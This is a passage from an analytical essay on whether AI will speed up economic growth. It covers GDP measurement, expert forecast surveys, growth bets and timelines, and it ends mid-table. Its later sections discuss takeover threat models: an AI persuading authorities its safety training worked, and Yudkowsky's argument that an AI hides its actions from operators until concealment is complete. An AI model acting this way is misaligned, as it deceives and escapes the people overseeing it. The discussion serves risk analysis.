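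Even if AI caused this whole difference, it would barely change national totals. Workers aged 22–25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the sample. If 38% of them worked in the most exposed occupations, a gap of 5.8 percentage points would reduce total employment by about 0.16% a year. AI also may not be the cause. A study in Denmark found similar patterns by age, but no connection to whether firms encouraged AI use. Another study found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring.

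As AI covers more of each job, adoption should speed up too, though weak links would still limit output.

### What GDP leaves out

Large technical gains can have little effect on output even when the statistics are accurate. *Paul Christiano’s definition of slow takeoff may be too narrow* gives the example of a basket of goods in which AI makes half the basket far cheaper to produce and the other half only slightly cheaper. Suppose each half costs $50 and the price of the second half doesn't change. If the first half becomes 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and $100 buys 1.8 baskets. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and $100 buys almost two. The further thousandfold fall in the cost of the first half raises output by only about 10%.

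People who want equal amounts of both halves really are only about twice as rich, so the small difference isn't an error. But it makes output a poor guide to how capable the technology has become.

Other problems come from how statisticians add up different goods. They weight each good by its price, and prices change. Suppose an economy produces 50 meals and 50 pages of translation a year, at $1 each. AI then cuts the price of a page to a hundredth of a cent, and people order 5,000 pages a year but still 50 meals.

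| Prices used as weights | Measured change in output |
|---|---|
| Old prices | 50 times as large |
| New prices | 1% larger |
| Prices updated continuously during a gradual fall | about twice as large |

The extra pages look enormously valuable at the old prices, but all 5,000 together are worth 50 cents at the new ones. If the prices used to calculate GDP are updated continuously, translation counts for less as it gets cheaper, so most of the later improvement hardly affects GDP. Smooth GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that technology is improving smoothly.

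US statisticians calculate growth at the prices of each pair of neighbouring periods, combine the results, and then link the periods into a chain. If the price of translation fell gradually over many years, measured output would roughly double. If the whole fall happened between one year and the next, measured output would rise to about seven times its earlier level. A sudden improvement can therefore add more to measured growth than a gradual one that ends in the same place, which matters for any test based on output doubling within a year.

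GDP also excludes what people gain from free goods. An hour of free tutoring from a chatbot adds nothing to GDP, even if the student would have paid $30 for it. If the student cancels a paid tutor, measured output falls. The gains from new goods are hard to measure because new goods have no earlier price. Statisticians can track the price of a chatbot subscription once people are buying it, but not how much people gained when chatbots first became available.

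*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) describes further gaps, including changes in quality and in how firms work. If a lawyer uses AI to write better contracts for the same fee, measured output stays the same unless statisticians adjust for quality. Such adjustments can affect figures for the whole economy. Revised software prices were the main reason statisticians raised their estimate of US investment in the third quarter of 2026, and overall GDP growth went from 3.4% to 4.3%.

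### Measuring AI output by quality

*Where is AI in GDP statistics* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. According to the newsletter Import AI, the estimate draws on US spending on AI computing, which rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing capacity grew faster than spending, at over 200% a year, because newer chips do more computation per dollar.

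The final step is to adjust for better software. For running AI, the adjustment uses changes in the price of a fixed level of performance on a test. If that price drops from $10 to $1, each dollar counts for ten times as much output. For training, it uses estimates of how much more efficient the algorithms have become. By this measure, AI output grew 2,271% in 2025, or nearly 24-fold, while spending grew 2.4-fold, so the price of a given amount of AI output must have fallen roughly tenfold.

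Some dispute that GDP misses AI's value. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) points out that people buy and sell the $250 billion of AI in the market, so GDP already includes it. A reader of Import AI similarly objected that GDP already adds up consumption, investment, government spending and net exports, so anyone who says it misses AI has to show which value falls outside those categories. The reader also called GDP a "trailing indicator", which shows what has happened rather than what is coming.

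The effect of the quality adjustment depends on which year's prices statisticians use. US spending on AI computing was about 0.3% of GDP in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025. If all of it were final output, quality-adjusted growth of 2,271% in that computing would add about 7 percentage points to 2025 GDP growth at 2024 prices, but only 0.7 points at 2025 prices. Without the adjustment, the increase in spending would add about 0.4 points.

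Even the low figure is probably too high, because much of this AI is an input to other products, such as insurance, rather than final output. Adjusting for AI quality changes GDP mainly when consumers, governments or foreigners buy AI directly, or when statisticians count it as investment. When the price of last year's performance falls tenfold, users also don't necessarily get ten times the value, because they may not need ten times as much of it.

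GDP statistics are very unlikely to omit enough growth for output to be doubling in four years. They would have to miss about 16 percentage points of growth a year, or $5.4 trillion in the United States. That is $20,000 in uncounted benefits for each of about 270 million adults in the first year, with even more added every year after that. Missing one percentage point would take about $1,200 per adult, which is conceivable for heavy users but high for most people, given how few used AI daily in 2025.

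Measurement could matter more later. Korinek and McKelvey worry that governments that plan budgets from ordinary statistics will underestimate the chance that AI takes over work whose wages they tax. They want statistical agencies to publish "satellite accounts" for AI, which would track spending, computing capacity and quality-adjusted output without changing the main GDP figures.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

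National productivity figures are too noisy for a small effect to show up soon. Suppose productivity growth varies by about one percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI added half a point a year, it would take about 16 years for the change to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it added five points, one year would be enough. The current figures can therefore rule out a large effect on measured growth, but not a small one.

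Data on individual firms would be more useful, especially if they combined AI use, hours and output. If slow diffusion is the main reason for low growth, output per hour should rise faster in firms that have reorganised around AI than in similar firms that have not. National growth should then continue to pick up as other firms reorganise too, even if AI stops improving.

If AI can do only a small part of the work, even the firms that use it most should see little change in total output per worker. A delivery firm, for example, might process orders much faster but deliver no more goods because it still needs the same number of drivers. Growth would then depend more on new abilities, such as better robots, than on wider use of existing ones. To test this, statisticians would need to regularly survey how much working time AI replaces on each task.

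If GDP is missing the gains, other measures should already show them. Researchers could count things directly, such as working programs or days spent waiting for a diagnosis, and check whether these improve faster than official output suggests. They could also ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without AI for a month. The Stanford researchers plan to use GDP-B, a separate project at the lab, to add an indicator of benefits outside the standard accounts to their tracker.

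The best available evidence suggests that GDP growth has changed so little because AI is spreading slowly and does a limited range of work. If firms were already producing much more in ways that national statistics miss, managers should notice, but nine in ten of those surveyed saw no measurable gain in productivity. However, much of the evidence on AI use dates from 2025, before the largest recent advances. A new survey of working hours would show whether AI use has since grown as fast as AI companies' revenue.

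## What growth do forecasters expect at a given level of capability?

A forecast of modest growth can reflect doubt that very capable AI will arrive or doubt that it would raise growth much. Suppose one forecaster gives such AI a 10% chance of arriving, and expects growth of 12% a year with it and 2% without it. Another is certain that it will arrive and expects growth of 3%. Both predict 3% on average, for different reasons. Asking forecasters to assume a level of capability and then predict growth separates the two doubts. Their answers are the most direct evidence of how they think capability and growth are related.

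### A survey that holds capability fixed

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked these questions about the United States. The team came from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers, and the main results combine the two groups. The team invited nearly 4,900 experts, so those who took part may not be typical.

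Respondents forecast growth overall and then under three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description | A capable assistant | An effective collaborator | Competes with the best human minds and workers, and can surpass them |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid advances, such as in solar cells | Automated researchers do years of work in days, weeks or months |
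| Freelance software work | Does about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | Does almost all jobs that take up to five days | Does it at least as well as any human freelancer |
| Physical work | Robots load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do this in any US home as fast as most people; robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robots do kitchen chores and fix plumbing in any home in the world, better than most people |

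In the scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than a professional's pay. The scenarios don't specify how many firms use AI, and Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration might delay its use.

Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. AI experts gave nearly the same answers, at 38%, 46% and 16%. The next table shows the median forecasts of annual US growth.

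| | Overall, 2025–29 | Slow, 2025–29 | Moderate, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2045–49 | Doubling time at the 2045–49 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 13 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 18 years |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 16 years |

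The overall forecast of 2.5% implies a doubling time of 28 years. Doubts about AI progress explain only a little of why the forecast is so low. If the economists all became certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for 2025–29 would rise by 0.8 percentage points, to 3.3%.

AI experts and economists therefore differ more about AI's economic effects than about its abilities. Under rapid progress, at least a quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, while three-quarters of the economists expect 4.5% or less. The AI experts also expect labour's share of output to fall further, to 40% compared with the economists' 45%. But only 47 AI experts answered the growth questions, and the margin of error around their 5.3% growth forecast runs from 3.5% to 7%. Half of the AI experts work in policy, so the gap between economists and AI company staff alone could be larger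 or smaller.

### How far this is from a four-year doubling

Output has to grow 19% a year to double in four years. Over four years, it would rise 15% at the economists' 3.5% and 23% at the AI experts' 5.3%. Respondents also gave a growth rate that they thought actual growth had only a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. For the late 2040s under rapid progress, the median AI expert chose 9.3%, which would double output in about eight years, and the median economist chose 7%, which would take about ten. World output has recently grown about one percentage point a year faster than US output, but adding that to the forecasts would barely narrow the gap to 19%.

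The survey could miss a period of faster growth because it has no forecasts for the years between 2030 and 2045. The earlier forecast runs from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. The later forecast covers 2045–49. If firms adopted the new systems during the 2030s, output could double in four years and growth could then fall back to 3.5%, as it does in the task model once automation stops.

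Most respondents probably didn't have such a burst in mind. The economists most often gave slow diffusion as their reason for expecting modest growth, and they compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Even so, the survey is better evidence of the growth people expect 15 years after rapid progress than of the growth they expect in the first few years.

The answers also predate most of the AI advances of 2026, which may make people think rapid progress is more likely without changing how much growth they expect from it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a separate panel in February 2026, respondents gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were much the same.

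### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, who wrote their paper for Anthropic's research institute, calculate growth from assumptions about AI instead of asking people to forecast it.

They use a version of the task model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Firms give each job, such as reviewing one contract, to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As AI takes over cognitive jobs, some cognitive workers have to look for other work, such as construction. Their search takes time and raises unemployment. AI also speeds up research, but physical tasks limit the speedup, which adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030.

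| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| Average growth from 2026 to 2030, if growth without AI were 2% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| Doubling time at that average rate | 29 years | 17 years | 8 years |

Growth speeds up towards the end of the period, reaching 15% by 2030 in the extreme scenario. At that rate, output doubles in five years. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. But total growth over the four years is only about 43%, far short of a four-year doubling. Even four full years at 15% would raise output by only 75%.

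The scenarios differ in three assumptions about capability: how many tasks AI affects, how much more productive it makes each one, and how often it does the work itself instead of helping a person. They also differ in how widely firms use AI and how many new tasks appear for people. Together, the assumptions in the extreme scenario imply that AI *performs* almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The model therefore shows how much growth would follow from a given amount of AI use, but firms with AI of a given ability might not use it that much.

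The survey's rapid scenario describes stronger AI than Anthropic's extreme scenario, which assumes no rapid advances in robotics. Yet economists expect 3.3% growth in the survey's scenario, while the model gives 15% in Anthropic's. The forecasts differ partly because the economists assumed much less use of AI. Under rapid progress, they expected generative AI to assist with only 24% of working hours by 2030.

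Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 US adults about the inputs to the model, such as when AI will be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks and how widely people will use it. Putting the median answers into the model gives GDP about 8% higher in 2030 than without AI, or average growth of about 4% a year. When Karger and colleagues asked the public for a growth rate directly, the median answer was 2.4%. The gap may arise because the samples and periods differ, because the model is too optimistic, or because people find it hard to work out what their expectations about AI imply for growth.

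### Public predictions of double-digit growth

Some people at AI companies expect far more growth than the survey's respondents. Moll and Imas collect several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice.

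Moll and Imas treat Douglas's prediction as growth of 100% a year, but its wording could mean much slower growth. Growth of 15% a year produces two doublings in a decade, and 23% produces three.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like conditions", according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Starting from roughly $34 trillion, that is nearly 7% growth a year for four years, which is less dramatic than the prediction sounds. Real growth would be lower still if the $44 trillion figure includes inflation.

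Lower forecasts can still be well above today's growth. The economist Gad Levanon expects US growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

Estimates from published models vary even more widely. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 points (Epoch AI's GATE model). In a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth is about 18% a year if AI can do all work within 20 years.

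| Prediction | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Levanon, to 2031 | 3–4% | 18–23 years |
| Moll and Imas, next 10–15 years | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Clark, to 2030 | nearly 7% | about 11 years |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation within 20 years | 18% | 4.2 years |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas read it | 100% | 1 year |

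Only the last two rates are high enough to double output within four years.

These figures can't be compared as directly as the survey answers, because they make different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu's estimate assumes that firms will profitably automate only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Aschenbrenner's comes from a chapter on the step from AGI to superintelligence, which goes beyond even the survey's rapid scenario. A model's result can also differ from its author's forecast. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

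### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, five people made three bets on whether US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, with all three bets at odds of 4 to 1.

| Bets on 15% growth | Stake | Bets against it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
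| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win if real US GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier. A recovery from a slump therefore doesn't count.

The bet uses official Bureau of Economic Analysis figures and counts only humans as people. It settles as soon as a qualifying quarter appears, or in early 2034 if none has. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate for the quarter decides the result. The stakes rise with inflation, and nobody has to set money aside in advance.

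At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of 15% growth is 20%, so its members need only think the chance is higher than that, and their opponents presumably think it is lower. Their exact probabilities are harder to infer, because people may also bet to make a public point, and money may be worth less to MacAskill's side if it wins, since the country will have suddenly become much richer.

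One year of 15% growth in US output per person is an easier target than a doubling of total output in four years. If output doubled in four years without a slump first, output per person would have to grow by about 18% a year on average, so at least one year would meet the bet's 15% threshold. A single year of 15% growth could also happen without a doubling. Anthropic's extreme scenario falls just short of the bet's threshold, because 15% growth in total output is about 14.4% per person when the population grows by 0.5%.

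An earlier bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, covers the whole world economy. *Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, quotes its terms. Barnett wins if, by January 2043, inflation-adjusted world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak. He also wins if world energy use rises by the same proportion, which protects him if output statistics miss much of the change.

### Why people who agree on capability disagree on growth

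Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's view that forecasters disagree mainly about AI itself by breaking down the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29. About 84% of the spread came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen.

This is good evidence about the economists in the survey but weaker evidence about the gap between economists and people such as Aschenbrenner, because few respondents may have held views about AI as strong as his. Published estimates also differ partly because some assume that AI can do all work and others assume it can do only a small part. Cunningham could therefore be right about the public debate even if economists who imagine the same AI still disagree.

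Respondents may also have imagined different levels of AI capability. Some may have pictured systems that barely qualify as rapid progress, and others far better ones. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Slower robotics progress could lower their growth forecasts considerably, because growth models depend heavily on whether machines can build more machines.

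A larger reason is that forecasters disagree about what firms will do with capable AI. Economists expect AI to assist with 62% of working hours by 2050 if progress is rapid. Suppose AI makes people 30% more productive whenever they use it, which is the top of the range found in workplace studies. Raising the share of hours AI assists with from about 6% to 62% would then increase output by 17%, or about 0.6% a year over 25 years. Much of the extra growth that economists forecast could therefore come from AI that only helps people. Someone who expects the same systems to replace workers and run factories will forecast much faster growth.

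Past growth also influences some forecasters more than others. The superforecasters cited historical trends more than any other reason, and the survey showed everyone a chart of past growth next to the question, which may have moved their answers closer to past rates. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that technologists and economists may start from different beliefs about the world, and that this matters more than their beliefs about AI. People who start from a growth model can reach very different rates, but a model can also give a low one. Full automation at today's ratio of capital to output gives only about 5%, close to the AI experts' forecast.

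Forecasts can also depend on how people think about the question. Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer a country will be in 15 years. Someone who finds 17% annual growth plausible may balk at a tenfold rise in output over that period, although the two predictions are almost the same. Moll and Imas also suspect that people at AI companies see rapid change around them and assume the rest of the economy will change as quickly. An economist surrounded by firms that have barely adopted AI could make the opposite mistake.

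Some respondents included disasters in their forecasts. One economist wrote that rapid progress could make people lose control of AI, destroying most of civilisation and stopping growth. Someone who thinks AI will be extremely powerful can therefore still forecast low growth.

Finally, people can expect the same future and still forecast different GDP growth. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that GDP growth is only weakly related to prosperity when we compare different ways technology might develop. If we could choose between two versions of 2046, we should often prefer the one in which GDP had grown more slowly. Two forecasters might both expect cures for most diseases and nearly free expert advice, yet one might forecast 4% growth and the other 15%, because they disagree about how much of the improvement would show up in GDP.

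## Could AI become decisive before growth speeds up?

Most growth forecasts estimate how much richer AI will make people, but people who worry about AI risk want to know how long anyone can still change the outcome. Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" for the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could be the day an AI takes over by force. Kokotajlo thinks it will probably come earlier, when a company deploys the AI or finishes training it, or even years before that, if weaker systems have already set things on a bad course. People will probably also lose their influence gradually rather than in a single day.

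### Two sets of abilities, two delays

Kokotajlo argues that faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities, each with its own delay:

start of rapid growth = date AI gains the abilities that raise output + time firms take to use them widely

point of no return = date AI gains the abilities that can cause it + time they take to have that effect

Suppose AI gains the abilities that raise output in 2028, and firms take five years to adopt them. Growth then speeds up in 2033. If AI gains the abilities needed for a takeover in 2030 but needs only one year to use them, the point of no return comes in 2031.

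Kokotajlo expects the second delay to be shorter for several reasons. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces to transform the economy, but a political faction could find a single system worth $1 million a day. Growth also requires new products, tests and factories, while wars and political struggles can end quickly, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

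An AI may not need to seize power openly. If its safety training failed, it would only have to help convince the authorities that the training had worked, and many respected people might already be saying so. After that, its position would improve with time.

People could also cause the point of no return themselves. A company that dismisses the risks could use its AI to win the public argument about them, or persuasive AI could damage public debate so badly that governments could no longer agree on a response.

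One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world, so some rise in growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that AI would have to automate perhaps 30% of human tasks to speed up growth, and that by then it could probably cause at least one kind of point of no return. That 30% is within the 25–44% of work that AI would have to take over to double output in four years. But the skills needed for a takeover might be among the last that AI acquires, so automating the easiest 30% of tasks might not be enough.

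Kokotajlo also says that uncertainty favours his view, because anyone who expects AI to become decisive at the same time as growth speeds up has to explain why both the abilities and the delays should match. This is a good reason to expect the dates to differ, but it doesn't show which comes first. The arguments about cost and adoption better support the claim that AI becomes decisive first, which Kokotajlo presents as reasonably likely rather than certain.

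### Empires before industry

Kokotajlo uses European empires as a historical precedent for gaining decisive power before growth speeds up. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Historians usually date the start of the industrial revolution to 1760, and growth in world output picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that people elsewhere had already passed a point of no return by 1700, because they could do little to stop Europe from dominating the world.

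A reader objected in the comments on the essay that growth had already become unusual in the conquering countries. Britain's population, a rough guide to its output, grew by about 0.1% a year between 1000 and 1500 but by 0.4% a year between 1500 and 1700, when world population grew by about 0.2% a year. An observer who followed the leading country would therefore have noticed the change earlier than one who followed world totals.

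Kokotajlo agreed that the leading country's output is a better measure and said the precedent now seemed weaker to him, but he still thought most of the argument held. The reader compared the historical pattern to US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven, where only at the end of the seven years does everyone agree that something fundamental has changed. If the point of no return came during the seven-year doubling, faster growth would have been some warning, but experts might still have been arguing about what it meant.

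The same applies to AI. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if its growth jumped from 2% to 20% and nothing changed elsewhere, world growth would rise by only about 4.5 percentage points. The change would be much clearer in US figures, but even those would not help if the AI had not yet been used outside the laboratory.

### Growth on trend until the end

Yudkowsky expects even less warning. In the exchange with Christiano, he predicted that world output would stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. Output tends to return to its trend after a shock, but an AI that could build its own microscopic factories could break the trend, with nothing to restore it.

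On this view, restrictions keep weaker AI from raising growth, and the most dangerous systems have a reason to hold back. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators will do nothing suspicious, because the other 5% could expose it. Once it can hide everything, it can act. A small improvement in concealment can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. For example, a plan with 50 steps, each with a 5% chance of discovery, would stay secret only 8% of the time. If the chance per step fell to 0.1%, the plan would stay secret 95% of the time.

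Christiano expected AI this powerful to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, with many people alarmed about it. He later told Kokotajlo that companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, which would give AI time to speed up growth before much better versions replaced it. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would lead to sensible action. He pointed out that governments did not rush to build more vaccine factories during the COVID-19 pandemic.

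If Christiano is right, economic growth should reach 10%, 20% and then 30% before AI can take control, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, growth should stay ordinary while AI test scores keep rising. The 3.1% growth in world output forecast for 2026 fits Yudkowsky's view. It also fits Christiano's if decisive AI is still many years away, because growth in his sum model barely rises until about four years before the first one-year doubling of output.

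Christiano himself no longer seems to think an AI takeover must be so far away. According to Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he said in late 2026 that AI could take over within 6–12 months, and called for a pause. World output will have grown only about 10% in the three years to the end of 2026, so it would have to grow by about 80% in 2027 to complete a four-year doubling by the end of that year. A takeover within 6–12 months would therefore almost certainly come before such a doubling. But Christiano only said that a takeover this soon was possible, and he may still think the doubling is more likely to come first.

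Serious alarm has come without rapid growth, which weakens one part of Christiano's original picture. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to its *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

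Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return instead of by economic growth. He asks whether there are small failures that people can learn from, many different AI systems, widespread awareness of the risk, several competing developers and a world already changing in strange ways. Several of these conditions hold to some degree in late 2026, while the economy grows at its usual pace.

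### Four combinations of capability and impact

Capability takeoff and impact takeoff can each be fast (about a year) or slow (many years). Published scenarios illustrate all four combinations.

| | Fast impact | Slow impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capability** | *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo's very expensive AI |
| **Slow capability** | Kokotajlo's delayed deployment | Christiano's sped-up industrial revolution |

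*AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, allows the least warning. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, when they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially. The US government starts paying serious attention only in early 2027. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Statisticians would publish two or three quarterly GDP reports between those two milestones.

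Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes both of the scenario's endings as grim. In one, people lose control of AI, and in the other, a few executives and politicians gain more power than anyone has ever had.

A small lead could matter a lot in such a takeoff. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, about 40% of them from leading AI companies, how large a lead the first company to automate its AI research would have. The typical answer was about three months, and the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead for safety. If automated research were ten times as fast as today's, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the present pace.

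In Kokotajlo's scenario of very expensive AI, the AI also appears quickly but changes the economy slowly. A government and a technology company pool the country's largest computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI persuades the authorities that its safeguards are adequate, and the point of no return passes. At that price, doing the work of 1% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would cost about $720 trillion a year, around six times world output, but running one copy around the clock would cost only about $88 million a year.

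In this scenario, world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. The growth still comes too late to serve as a warning. Whoever controls one project holds power, and the public may see steadily rising incomes as reassuring. If the cost of running the AI for an hour fell tenfold every year, the AI would take about 2.7 years to become as cheap as a worker paid $20 an hour.

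In Kokotajlo's scenario of delayed deployment, companies spend years inventing profitable uses for weaker AI, but the inventions take several more years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Products, profits and small accidents give people warning. Many developers compete, and the public is alarmed well before AI becomes dangerous, so governments have time to act. The point of no return still comes before growth speeds up. Growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year, partly because research has accelerated sharply by then. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though people had years to prepare.

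Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the industrial revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. If we date that revolution from 1760 to 1850, the AI version would last between about 11 months and nine years. Only the slower part of this range belongs in the bottom right of the table. Over nine years, governments could notice the change in growth figures early enough to pass laws and hold elections on the subject. Competitors could also catch up, because a three-month lead is small compared with nine years.

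A slow capability takeoff could also be a deliberate choice. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the team behind *AI 2027*, countries agree to slow down. Kommersant's *На земле только и говорят, что об ИИ* describes the main terms: a temporary halt to training the most powerful models, research open to international scrutiny, and data centres and chip factories that other countries could quickly disable if anyone broke the deal. Firms could keep adopting existing AI during the halt, so growth might rise while capability barely moved. The plan calls for an agreement before truly superhuman systems exist, so countries can't wait for faster growth as proof that they need it.

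### How the *AI 2027* forecast has changed

The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner reported that the team now expected autonomous AI coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). According to Longterm Wiki, the team replied that the press had misrepresented its update and that it had never been confident of 2027.

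In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened. Measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would move the takeoff from 2027 to a period between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised their estimate to 75%. At that pace, the takeoff would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

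AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median date for the "automated coder" milestone went from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a larger change in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That implies that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that the original scenario reached five months later. Every author now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

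AI progress was behind the scenario on most published measures in July but ahead of it on research speed in November. If the new forecast is right, and firms take years to adopt what the researchers produce, AI could become decisive while growth is still close to 3%. But the forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

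### Measures that could give earlier warning

The speed-up of AI research is closely connected to the point of no return because it affects how quickly more dangerous abilities arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), calls this speed-up the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. It suggests that once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners should rethink any assumption that AI is far off. Companies hold most of the data needed to track this and have little reason to reveal it to competitors.

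It is easier for outsiders to measure the length of tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that this length began growing 40% faster in October 2024, a few months after a similar acceleration in overall test scores. But according to an Anthropic text that 53AI reproduces, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, which is close to the longest that METR's tests could measure.

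It is also unclear how long a task AI must complete before it can replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers to their model. They assume that the programmers' gain above normal speed doubles at regular intervals. If programmers are 1.5 times as fast today, the gain is 0.5, and three doublings would raise it to 4, making them five times as fast.

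Financial markets might also react early, because investors can pay for expected growth years in advance. Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a much better guide than world output. But share prices also move with interest rates and enthusiasm, so they would be a poor basis for a legal limit.

### Limits based on prediction error

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using a measure of capability to decide when AI companies should stop and improve their safeguards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested setting limits on how far AI may exceed people. Companies would show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman preferred perplexity as the main measure, alongside other tests.

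Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability, *p*, to the token that actually comes next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own code.

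| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
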